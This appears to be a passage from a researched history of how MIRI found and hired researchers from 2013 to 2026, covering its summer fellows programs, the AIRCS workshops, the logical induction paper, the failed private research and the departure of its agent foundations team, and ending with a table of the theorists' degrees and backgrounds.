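Bárász had attended MIRI's earliest workshops and was lead author on the paper about programs that use proofs to cooperate. The 2015 summer events led to a job offer, but in December 2015 he postponed his start until 2016. In October 2016, MIRI still listed him as due to join, along with Abram Demski. Participants at the December 2013 workshop had examined Demski's work on logical uncertainty.

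Garrabrant's case best shows what a long program could do. He had a year of graduate school left and was deciding between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. During the three weeks, he met people who made him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an unusual time. He finished his PhD in five months. While finishing, he posted a stream of new results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site MIRI had launched for this kind of research, so MIRI could watch him work for months after the program ended. MIRI also paid him for part of that period as a research associate, a role for people at other institutions that had become a paid one in 2015. Garrabrant guessed that without the program he would most likely have arrived half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc instead.

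A job advertisement plays no part in any of these five accounts. All five people had known MIRI or its circle for some time and had good alternatives in universities, technology or finance. They usually changed their plans because they had spent time with people who took the work seriously. Soares had a similar experience. He told CFAR that MIRI brought him on after the December 2013 workshop because Benja Fallenstein asked after him, and that without her he would have taken at least a couple more years to get involved.

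He also thought that MIRI had been badly short of talent from 2013 to 2016. If one of its researchers had not joined, he said, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team rather than a replacement. This is surprising, because MIRI had received 227 serious workshop applications in half a year. Either very few people could do the work, or MIRI recognised ability only in people it knew well, and an employer in Soares's position would have found it hard to tell which.

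MIRI's research team grew more slowly than expected in 2016, according to its *2016 in review* (2017), but money was not the main obstacle. Income rose by 44% that year to almost $2.3 million. Two specialist posts stayed empty. One was for a type theorist, who studies the formal languages behind many proof-checking programs. MIRI took applications but decided to leave the post open for at least six more months while it settled in other researchers. The other was a postdoc at UC Berkeley on a joint project with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of the standard AI textbook. MIRI had won a $75,000 grant for the project, but it could not fill the post in time and had to cancel. Two vacancies are limited evidence, and MIRI left one of them open partly by choice, but they contrast sharply with the five offers of 2015.

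### Sixteen days in 2016

The second program was shorter than the first, and MIRI planned it to be smaller and more focused. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) offered free room and board and a chance for staff and potential collaborators to get to know each other while working on open problems. The 14 attendees included undergraduates, startup founders, and assistant professors.

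Participants began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a day off. They then took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda and spent three days on joint research, much as they would have at a MIRI workshop, before another day off. In the last three days, they talked one-to-one with MIRI researchers, planned future work, and practised forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has people put probabilities on future events and scores them afterwards. They also discussed "security mindset", the habit of looking for the ways a system could fail before an attacker finds them.

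The program set aside five days for MIRI's own research, including two for lessons, which was less time than a one-week workshop gave. It was probably no better than a workshop at testing mathematical ability, but it was much better at showing whether participants and MIRI's staff would enjoy working together. MIRI said the program's main purpose was teaching and that finding future hires was a useful extra.

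Starting with CFAR's material gave everyone a common way of discussing disagreements. In one technique, "double crux", two people who disagree look for a belief that, if false, would change both their minds. Soares thought it had helped his researchers collaborate, and estimated that what the staff had gained from CFAR accounted for 5–10% of MIRI's research output. This share would be hard to measure, and CFAR was collecting such estimates to show its own value.

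MIRI treated established academics differently. Just before the fellows program, it held a 22-day colloquium with the Future of Humanity Institute. Russell opened the colloquium, and more than 50 people from 25 institutions came to give talks and join weekend workshops, but only 15 were there on an average day. The colloquium started some new collaborations, but unlike the fellows, the visiting professors did not spend two weeks living with MIRI's researchers and considering a change of career.

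### What MIRI was looking for by 2016

In October 2016, MIRI's staff answered questions from the public in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016). By then, half the research team had started work on a new machine learning agenda that Taylor led. One person asked what made an ideal MIRI researcher.

Taylor answered by describing someone who can think about "thorny philosophical problems" and state parts of them mathematically. Her example was logical uncertainty. Researchers had begun with a vague question about how to reason well when mathematical facts are unknown. They turned some of their thoughts into formal requirements, proved that some combinations were possible and others impossible, and eventually found a way to meet many of the requirements at once.

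Soares largely agreed, but his ideal researcher would also have a personal view of what it takes to design an AI with the right goals, and that view would hold up well under scrutiny. They would choose problems because they lead towards a solution of the whole, not just because they looked interesting. Malo Bourgon, by then the chief operating officer, added that MIRI was giving priority to people who could write well and quickly.

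Neither Soares nor Taylor mentioned olympiad medals. MIRI now wanted philosophical skill in every researcher, which answered Wei Dai's main objection to the 2012 plan. Soares and Taylor's account described the job better than Muehlhauser's list of six requirements, but was harder to recruit for because the qualities it described were harder to check than a medal. Three days of joint research might show whether a person can make a vague problem precise, but judging their whole picture of AI safety takes long conversations, and the judge's own picture inevitably affects the verdict, as Steinhardt had worried in 2013.

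Taylor's career at MIRI is some evidence against that worry. Soares guessed that without her, MIRI would probably have had no machine learning agenda. After hiring Taylor, who had studied machine learning, MIRI moved towards the methods its 2013 critics had favoured. The people MIRI recruited were therefore also deciding which problems it worked on.

### Logical induction

The team's main result was *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on logical uncertainty. Malo Bourgon (2016) explains that MIRI had split this problem into two parts. First, probabilities should respect known logical relations. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to at most 1. Second, probabilities should reflect observed patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of pi expects 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even without a proof. MIRI had an algorithm for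 each part, but the two seemed incompatible.

"Logical Induction" handles both parts with a single condition taken from markets. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, with the reasoner's probability as the price. If the shares for "outputs 3" and "outputs 7" cost $0.70 and $0.50, a trader who sells one of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1, for a certain profit of at least $0.20. If the prices stayed that way, the trader could repeat this every day and make unlimited profits. Prices that never came to reflect a pattern in the digits of pi would offer a similar opportunity. A "logical inductor" is a reasoner whose prices never let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

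The central theorem is that a computer program can meet this condition. The program lists possible trading strategies, combines more and more of them into one large trader, and each day finds prices at which that trader can make almost nothing. The resulting probabilities provably converge to a consistent set, and they reflect patterns among provable statements long before anyone could prove the statements one by one. A logical inductor also comes to estimate its own probabilities accurately without paradox. MIRI had planned to spend less of 2016 on agents that reason about themselves, because it thought it lacked the tools, but then found that logical induction solved a number of its outstanding problems in that area. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the program is far too slow to use. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, Soares said that practical advanced AI would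 almost certainly not be based on logic. He expected any such system to face questions it had no time to settle by deduction, and wanted a theory of how it should reason about them.

Garrabrant wrote the paper with Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor. A colleague recalled that Garrabrant had the idea on his walk to work. Two of the five had attended the 2015 summer program. Of the other three, one had come through helping to found CFAR, one through a CFAR workshop, and one through reading the Sequences and then attending a research workshop. The paper is the first example a defender of MIRI's way of recruiting would cite, but it doesn't prove that the summer program made the difference, since Garrabrant had been making progress on MIRI's problems before he attended. The program does seem to have brought him to Berkeley sooner.

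### Finding researchers or making them

CFAR tried to measure this kind of effect across all its alumni. It counted 159 people out of 894 who seemed likely to do more good because of their contact with CFAR (CFAR, 2017). Fifteen of the 159 had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it. CFAR's staff scored the size of each improvement from 0.1 to 10. By that measure, a place on one of its special AI programs, which included the summer fellows programs, was associated with about 3.3 times as much improvement as a place at an ordinary workshop.

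The figure is the average of 3.7 and 2.9, which come from two methods of dividing credit when someone had attended several events. Neither method separates the effect of teaching from the effect of selection. As CFAR acknowledged, people who give up weeks of their summer for AI safety are more likely to end up working on it, whatever they learn there. About half of the alumni did not answer the survey, and CFAR was evaluating its own work.

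Of the 22 alumni whom CFAR studied more closely, 12 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Most of the 22 had looked especially promising to CFAR when they first arrived. Four of the nine who did technical work on AI safety said that a special AI program had been the most influential part of their contact with CFAR, although only about one in nine of CFAR's programs were special AI programs. This fits the histories of MIRI's 2015 recruits. The programs seem to have been good at moving people who were already interested into full-time work, but there is much less evidence that they created that interest.

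### Later editions and their cost

The 2017 edition, called the AI Summer Fellows Program, was free again and ran from 8 to 25 September, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program*. In 2018 the program lasted 18 days and had room for 20 to 24 participants. Applicants filled in a short form, and a member of MIRI's staff interviewed the finalists. One reader wanted to attend, but the dates clashed with three large AI conferences. The organisers answered that academic calendars and their own staff's availability had left them little choice. The clash mattered little to mathematics students, but it put off the machine learning researchers whom critics wanted MIRI to meet.

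By 2019 the program had returned to its old name and selected participants more thoroughly. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) describes an extended retreat for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the California coast. Participants had to stay on site for the two weeks, largely undistracted and with no big deadlines soon afterwards. MIRI had replaced the two-minute form of 2015 with a longer one. The stated goal of its *MSFP 2019 participant application* (2019) was to get a sense of the applicant "as a person and as a thinker", and applicants might also have one or two interviews.

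CFAR's Anna Salamon later credited these programs with doing a great deal to bring in research staff, but wrote that "most of our least stable people" had come out of them as well. The remark was part of her explanation of why working at CFAR had been hard on people. In her view, a four-day workshop often helps, but spending many weeks or months in a row in workshops or something like them can do harm, because people need ordinary daily work to find out whether a new way of thinking is any good and to settle back into their longer-term selves. In 2013 she had expected a stint at CFAR to make people more capable, and she had not foreseen this harm.

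Salamon gave no numbers, and a reader reasonably asked what concrete harm she had seen. A long retreat about the possible end of humanity may attract people who are already struggling and unsettle some who are not. But the length and isolation that worried her also made the program useful for recruiting, because they gave people the time and company to reconsider their careers. As an experiment, CFAR planned to replace the summer program with a series of shorter workshops.

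## 2018 to 2026: Workshops for computer scientists and the end of theory hiring

While the summer programs kept recruiting mathematicians, MIRI also began recruiting programmers. At the end of 2017, it announced that it wanted around ten new research staff within two years, and donors had given enough to pay for them. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI said it wanted exceptional software engineers because it planned to test some of its ideas in working code.

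A year later, Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that until recently MIRI had known only one way to speed up its research, which was to add more of "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had since come up with research ideas that needed a lot of software, and good engineers from many backgrounds could help with those.

The most ambitious idea was to replace gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. The resulting systems can work very well, but nobody chooses how they work inside, and MIRI thought they would be too opaque to make safe. It wanted a foundation that people could understand from the start. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, and engineers could often tell whether a step had worked by whether the computer accepted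 the program.

MIRI relaxed its requirements accordingly. In 2012 Muehlhauser had wanted mathematicians at the level of olympiad medallists. Soares asked for the ability of a very good Google programmer, and told readers they did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". They also did not need a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience. MIRI had previously insisted that recruits share its taste in research problems very closely, but now it accepted a fairly close match.

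Even so, the posts were hard to fill. In November 2018 Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, expected MIRI to hire about ten engineers over the next year. A year later he counted about five. One reason was that he had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he first thought. Another was that some of the people he most wanted turned MIRI down, usually for other work they considered important. But he knew of one who preferred to stay in a comfortable, highly paid job, and another who thought advanced AI was too far off to be urgent.

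### Why the research was private

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that its ideas might help others build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Computers round most numbers, and interval arithmetic deals with the errors by storing a lower and upper bound for each number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an idea like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

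He also thought that working in public was making his researchers timid. Many of them avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported that they could think more freely in closed retreats. Publishing takes time too, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished thoughts. He compared MIRI's work to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

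The first drawback on Soares's own list was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. Because it would share less of its work, it would have fewer chances to try working with people before hiring them. Soares promised to work hard to make up for this, and pointed candidates to workshops, internships and conversations with Shlegeris.

He expected the policy to speed up research on balance. After leaving MIRI, Demski thought that secrecy had slowed it down significantly, because secret work gets less feedback. Highly secretive work had also left him somewhat burned out, and he had never been clear about what was supposed to happen if MIRI found something good enough. MIRI later gave slow progress as one reason for abandoning the private research. This fits Demski's view better, although the work might have been just as slow in public.

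### Four days in Bodega Bay

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was the main workshop series for meeting these engineers. MIRI and CFAR started it in February 2018. CFAR reported roughly nine workshops a year, while MIRI counted eight in 2018 and eight in 2019. About 15 people attended each workshop.

According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the workshops lasted four days and took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast half an hour's walk from the ocean. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. Participants spent their days on talks, classes, discussions and walks, and their evenings on games, a night hike or more discussion.

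About half the curriculum was reasoning exercises and the other half was AI alignment, including approaches from outside MIRI, such as Paul Christiano's. One exercise was "circling", in which people sit in a group and try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. In another session, Salamon asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk at all might be a bad idea. The staff knew the subject could frighten people and tried to let them approach it at their own pace.

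In a talk comparing computers with biology, Shlegeris multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire, did a similar calculation for computer processors, and concluded that a present-day supercomputer should be able to simulate a human. He then asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. A recruiter can learn a lot from the answers, much as MIRI's staff had learned from watching people work in 2013. But AIRCS participants did not spend the week trying to prove theorems, so the workshop was a much weaker test of research ability.

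MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking it liked, above all functional programmers. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, knew many of them and helped a great deal with recruiting. People could apply or nominate a friend, but Shlegeris admitted only those he judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". Mathematicians and physicists could also attend, despite the workshops' name. MIRI still used its older channels too. Shlegeris once spent five days travelling along the East Coast with a group of effective altruists to meet local groups and readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists.

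MIRI could follow up a workshop with a paid internship or a job trial. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports that the year's nine interns cost about $170,000 and stayed two and a half months on average. MIRI had raised intern pay because engineers could earn so much elsewhere. Shlegeris also managed a small grant program, funded by Open Philanthropy, that let skilled people take three to six months off to retrain. It made two grants in 2018, and one recipient went on to a research job at the Partnership on AI, a different nonprofit. By the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) described AIRCS as the typical source of its hires and job trials. Mathematicians interested in agent foundations still had the summer program, which drew over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018.

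### An applicant's account

The most detailed account of AIRCS by a participant comes from Arthur Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory who applied to MIRI in 2019. He published it on LessWrong after MIRI turned him down. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to the account and to replies from MIRI staff.

Milchior had discovered MIRI through HPMOR and then read the Sequences. In February 2019 he saw a Facebook post, shared by Yudkowsky, in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in effective altruism to apply. Milchior was not exactly a software engineer or an effective altruist, but he preferred to let MIRI decide. He took an online programming quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second technical. MIRI then gave him a paid programming project to do in 14 hours over two days, and invited him to AIRCS. Two hours at MIRI's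 rate paid more than a French doctoral student earned in a day.

At the workshop, he could not forget that MIRI was still deciding about him. CFAR's exercises asked people to work on a real personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he needed a job. The instructor helping him with it might later give an opinion on whether to hire him. In the circles, he had to talk about his feelings in front of the same people. On the last day, before he knew the result, he filled in a feedback form on the workshop, which for him was part of a job interview. Half a week later, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further for the time being.

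Milchior and Shlegeris agreed about most of the basic facts. Shlegeris thought Milchior was really smart and a good programmer, and said he had done well on the project. He confirmed that the workshop had been decisive. Beforehand, he had guessed that Milchior did not know enough about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, and the workshop had seemed to confirm it. He also agreed that combining a workshop with a job application was awkward, and wished he knew how to do it better. Salamon said that Milchior's complaints made sense to her and that she hoped to find a better format eventually.

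Milchior and Shlegeris disagreed about how much MIRI had told Milchior. Milchior suggested warning applicants that parts of the workshop would be awkward for them. Shlegeris believed he already gave this warning, and considered himself unusually open with applicants. Milchior conceded that he might have forgotten the warning, but he did not recall hearing that Shlegeris had doubts about his background. He suspected that Shlegeris had been less clear than he thought.

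The purpose of AIRCS was also in dispute. When Milchior first raised the problem, someone from MIRI told him to treat the workshop as a chance to meet people rather than an interview. Replying to his post, Salamon said AIRCS was partly, but not entirely, a MIRI recruiting program, since she hoped participants would go on to a range of careers in AI safety. *CFAR Progress Report and Future Plans* (2019), from a few weeks earlier, describes AIRCS as "designed to recruit and train programmers" for alignment research and as intended mainly to benefit MIRI's research programs.

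MIRI's public invitation to the workshops, by contrast, describes a place for discussion and for learning some "thinking tools", and doesn't mention jobs. MIRI's annual reviews and fundraising posts openly discuss AIRCS as a way to hire, but they were written mainly for donors. Someone who had read only the invitation could easily have missed how much MIRI wanted from the workshop.

Milchior's account is better evidence of how he felt than of what other people said. He tried to write as much as possible before he got MIRI's answer, but he thought the rejection had probably affected the rest. He also reported that a speaker's failure to simulate a worm's brain had turned out to be good for AI safety, but the speaker replied that he had never believed this. Milchior admitted he was starting to be frightened by how much he had got wrong. Another reader who recognised his description had in fact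 attended a different CFAR workshop, in 2016.

### Did recruits have to agree with MIRI?

Milchior had told MIRI before the workshop that he was not convinced AI was a serious risk. At AIRCS he kept asking why the staff thought it was, and one of them told him that his questions meant he did not really understand the risks. He guessed that this was why MIRI rejected him. Shlegeris said the reason was that Milchior lacked background in AI safety. The two reasons are hard to tell apart, since people who have read little about AI risk tend to be unconvinced by it. Steinhardt had suspected in 2013 that Yudkowsky rated people by how far they agreed with him, and an employer has many chances to do the same without noticing during a four-day discussion of AI risk.

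Kmett replied that he had greatly enjoyed talking to Milchior, and that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at that moment. He was sorry that MIRI had not taken it further. Kmett had been to about eight or ten of the workshops, partly to find out which ways of talking about AI risk worked with "hardcore" computer scientists.

Kmett's own job is some evidence that MIRI did not demand full agreement. By his account, Soares gave him a lot of freedom to choose his work, which was mostly peripheral to MIRI's projects. He wanted to improve the programming languages used for highly reliable software, and he could not do all of this in private because some of it needed feedback from outsiders. But Kmett was already famous among functional programmers, and MIRI had much less reason to make such an arrangement with an unknown internship applicant.

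### How many people AIRCS brought in

Of the people who attended in 2018, one joined MIRI full time and four became interns. In its review of the year, MIRI thought around ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. This was too optimistic. According to CFAR's progress report, MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates in total by December 2019, so at most five of those ten had joined by then.

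Sixteen workshops with 15 people each would have had about 240 participants. On that estimate, MIRI hired one in 40. Two of the 34 guests at its 2013 research workshops, or one in 17, joined the staff the following March. The comparison is biased toward the earlier workshops. MIRI had already known many of those guests, while AIRCS was looking for people MIRI did not yet know, so one would expect a lower rate from AIRCS. Some AIRCS participants were also still in the hiring process at the end of 2019.

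The progress report counts 12 AIRCS graduates who took jobs or internships in technical safety research, at organizations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's alignment team. Three had already left. CFAR, which was raising money at the time, judged that AIRCS had played a real part in nine of the 12 cases. It admitted that such judgements are difficult, because neither CFAR nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshop.

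MIRI's research team grew by eight people in the two years after the 2017 announcement. A ninth, due to start in February 2020, would bring the team to 20, including someone on a six-month trial. MIRI had come close to its target of adding ten. If all six AIRCS graduates joined the research team, the workshops supplied most of its growth. MIRI planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020 and expected to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

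### CFAR as a route into MIRI

AIRCS also changed CFAR. In a LessWrong discussion in October 2021, a former staff member said that CFAR's total effort and teaching between 2015 and 2018 were mostly not a "funnel into MIRI". CFAR did run some programs for that purpose, such as the summer fellows program, and watched for promising people at its ordinary workshops.

The same person recalled that from 2018 to 2020, AIRCS grew from a largely independent project that used CFAR's logistical help into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Another participant in the discussion understood Salamon to be saying that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground in those years. CFAR's own figures are fairly close to this. It spent about a third of its staff time on AIRCS, and AIRCS and the summer program together made up about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019.

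By then, CFAR's alumni were common throughout the field. In its progress report, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of CFAR workshop, and CFAR thought its workshops had played a real part in at least 15 of their careers. It also thought it had helped MIRI far more than the other organizations, and advised donors who placed a low value on MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact too.

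The workshops were hard on the staff, who spent about a third of their working days at them and worked nearly all their waking hours during each one. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by the end of 2019, five gave burnout as a substantial reason.

### The private research fails and AIRCS stops

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares explained why he thought the private research had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work, partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had done the work badly.

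This left MIRI with people it had hired for a project it no longer believed in. Some left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue the research or turned to new experiments. Because most of their work was secret, those who left had less to show a new employer than researchers who had published.

The more mathematical research continued, and part of it was public. Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way to describe an agent without assuming from the start where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, worked with Alex Appel, a former MIRI summer intern, to develop "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner can consider. MIRI called both its most interesting public work of the year, so the theory team was then doing better than the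 engineering project that had overtaken it.

The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic then stopped them. Salamon said in the 2021 discussion that they did not restart mainly because the research programs had ended. MIRI had sponsored AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it because it needed to hire for those programs, a need it no longer had. In another discussion, she wrote that she had in practice been trying to help MIRI recruit, but that MIRI was "mostly not recruiting, or at least not in the way it used to be".

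MIRI made no effort to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022, according to a footnote in its 2024 strategy update, and the team stayed the same size. MIRI also helped to set up a shared office for other AI safety groups. Although it had complained of a shortage of talent for a decade, it often told researchers and engineers who did not obviously fit its narrower interests to apply to one of those groups, Redwood Research.

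### The theorists leave

The strategy update made policy and public communication MIRI's main priorities. MIRI had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and a little more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. Research came third, but MIRI still promised to continue its alignment work and expand the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI was supporting various technical research programs.

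In a footnote to the update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new order of priorities, arguing that over the medium to long term MIRI could contribute more through research than through communication. She wanted more experimental work, and thought the agent foundations team's experience could help produce theory that regulators could use. A reader of Malo Bourgon's update wondered whether MIRI's staff could switch to policy and outreach, since MIRI might have recruited them for technical knowledge, general rationality and optimism about solving alignment.

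The theorists did not make that switch. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team inside MIRI, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus but decided against it. They also decided against letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own money, an arrangement MIRI already had with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

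The theorists lost their jobs because the two people who had most wanted such a team no longer thought it could succeed. A lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision. MIRI had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. It expected to spend more in 2025 than in 2024.

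A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the decision surprising even on MIRI's own terms. The reader argued that a halt to AI development is meant to give people time to solve certain problems, so MIRI should want somebody to keep working on them. The argument depended on MIRI believing that a halt was likely enough, and would last long enough, for the research to matter. Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted that people could solve alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first and leave the problem to those smarter people, though the reader thought that even they would want as much earlier work as possible.

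Demski lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to the discussions that led to the closure, and then to job and grant applications. In August he still had no funding and asked readers for monthly donations. Several readers told him to offer much more expensive subscriptions in case somebody was willing to pay for one. He planned to continue roughly the same research, because people inside and outside MIRI had told him this was better than switching. He still worked mainly on tiling agents and the question of when such an agent can trust a smarter successor.

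Some people at MIRI remained proud of the team. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agents. The employee also thought that MIRI's larger research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but that essentially nothing had come of it.

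### Whom MIRI hires in 2025 and 2026

After the theorists left, MIRI wanted communications specialists and technical governance researchers. Technical governance covers practical problems in controlling AI, such as how one country could check that another was keeping an agreement to stop training more powerful systems. Neither job requires the kind of original mathematics that Garrabrant and Demski did.

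MIRI recruited communications staff by open advertisement, whereas in 2014 it had sent would-be theorists to a workshop first. After Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, MIRI wanted more staff to try many new ways of reaching the public in 2026. In its LessWrong advertisement, *MIRI Comms is hiring*, it gave a likely salary range of $80,000 to $160,000 for most junior and senior staff, and invited candidates worth far more, such as a national media figure, to say so. MIRI has since closed applications.

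The technical governance team still uses a trial period, though a longer one than the research workshops offered. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications in December 2025 for an eight-week fellowship between February and August 2026. Fellows work full time and receive $1,200 a week. They spend the first week in Berkeley, choosing a project from the team's list or designing their own, and the other seven weeks carrying it out, which they can do from home. One of the main aims is to find people to hire permanently.

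The suggested projects were far from the agent foundations work that the job once involved. A fellow might look for ways to detect from a chip's activity whether someone is secretly using it to train an AI, examine the US president's legal powers to halt AI development, or study past arms control treaties for ways to build trust between rival countries. Brewer and Barnett wanted applicants with experience in research or policy who could work alone for long stretches. They also wanted people who "care deeply about existential risk", much as Muehlhauser had in 2012.

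The fellowship team posted *Announcing* on LessWrong as well as on its own site, so the community MIRI grew out of still hears about its openings. But MIRI's *Careers* now advises early-career researchers to apply to one of five outside programs in which members of the team mentor, including the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. Other organisations therefore do much of the early selection and training that MIRI and CFAR once did.

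## Degrees, fields and contest records of the theorists MIRI hired

By 2020 MIRI had hired ten people to work full time on its mathematical theory. Three had doctorates, all in mathematics. Five came from software or finance and five from universities. MIRI did not announce that any of them had won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The counts cover the ten people who took permanent, full-time research posts from 2013 onwards and worked mainly on agent foundations or the mathematics of safe machine learning. The table also includes two people whom the counts leave out. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, so he was not recruited. Mihály Bárász agreed to join in 2015 but postponed his start, and he was not among the four new full-time researchers named in MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

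| Theorist | Hired | Highest degree | Field | Contest record | Previous position | Earlier work in logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Founder | None | None | Not stated | None | Not applicable |
| Fallenstein | 2014 | Bachelor's, Vienna | Mathematics | Not stated | Graduate student, Bristol | Three MIRI reports |
| Soares | 2014 | Bachelor's, university not stated | Computer science, economics | Some regional wins | Engineer, Google | One MIRI report |
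| LaVictoire | 2015 | PhD, UC Berkeley | Mathematics | Not stated | Data scientist, Quixey | Joint paper on programs that cooperate |
| Taylor | 2015 | Master's, Stanford | Computer science | Not stated | Student | Not stated |
| Critch | 2015 | PhD, UC Berkeley | Mathematics (algebraic geometry) | Not stated | Trader, Jane Street | Not stated |
| Garrabrant | 2015 | PhD, UCLA | Mathematics (combinatorics) | Not stated | Graduate student | Posts on MIRI's research forum |
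| Bárász | Deferred | Master's, Eötvös Loránd, Budapest | Mathematics | Perfect IMO score | Engineer, Google | Lead author of the paper on programs that cooperate |
| Herreshoff | 2017 | Bachelor's, Stanford | Mathematics | Two Putnam honorable mentions | Engineer, Google | Joint papers with MIRI |
| Eisenstat | 2017 | Not stated (studied at Waterloo) | Mathematics | Not stated | Google | Research at Waterloo, papers with MIRI |
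| Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Bachelor's, Chicago | Mathematics | Not stated | PhD student in logic, UC Berkeley | "Logical Induction" |
| Demski | 2017 | Not stated (PhD at Southern California in progress) | Computer science | Not stated | Graduate student | A method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements |

Most of this information comes from MIRI's announcement of its 2015 hires, the notice introducing Eisenstat and Herreshoff (MIRI, 2017), and the biographies on MIRI's team page. Where an entry is "Not stated", the theorist may well have a degree or a medal that MIRI never mentioned.

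### Three doctorates, all from one year

In 2011 nobody on MIRI's staff had a PhD. Neither of the two theorists it hired in 2014 had one, but three of the four it hired in 2015 did. None of the four who joined in 2017 is known to have finished one, although two had started.

One of those two, Demski, had accepted a fellowship "pending the completion of his PhD", according to MIRI's *September 2016 newsletter* (2016). His biography on MIRI's team page after he arrived still described him as completing the degree, so MIRI seems not to have required him to finish first. The other, Benson-Tilsen, was on leave from his doctoral program.

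For a while in 2016, half of MIRI's six theorists had doctorates. LaVictoire and Taylor had left by July 2017, and Critch took a leave of absence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI scaled back its machine learning agenda because it had lost those three. With the four new recruits, MIRI then had seven active theorists, including Yudkowsky, of whom only Garrabrant had a doctorate.

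MIRI had already seen its 2017 recruits do this kind of work, though. Herreshoff had attended the first research workshop in 2012 and had since helped with three of MIRI's main results. Benson-Tilsen was a co-author of "Logical Induction", and Eisenstat had written several pieces with MIRI, including a counterexample to a conjecture about the lengths of proofs. This work was better evidence that they could do the job than a thesis in another branch of mathematics.

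The theorists without doctorates also tended to stay longer. In May 2026, two years after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, three of the ten were still listed on MIRI's *Team* page, Soares as president and Eisenstat and Fallenstein under research. None of the three is known to have a doctorate. This may be weak evidence of their commitment, since a PhD gives people more job options.

### Who had trained in logic

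Seven of the ten had studied mathematics, and the other three computer science. Only two had any announced training in mathematical logic, and none had a doctorate in it when hired. Eisenstat had done research in the subject at Waterloo, and Benson-Tilsen had entered Berkeley's doctoral program in logic and the methodology of science.

In his doctorate, Critch applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models. Algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, relies heavily on abstract algebra, which Louie Helm had left off his course list for recruits. Garrabrant had used theoretical computer science to count combinatorial structures, which was a little closer to MIRI's problems. MIRI did not say which branch of mathematics LaVictoire had worked in.

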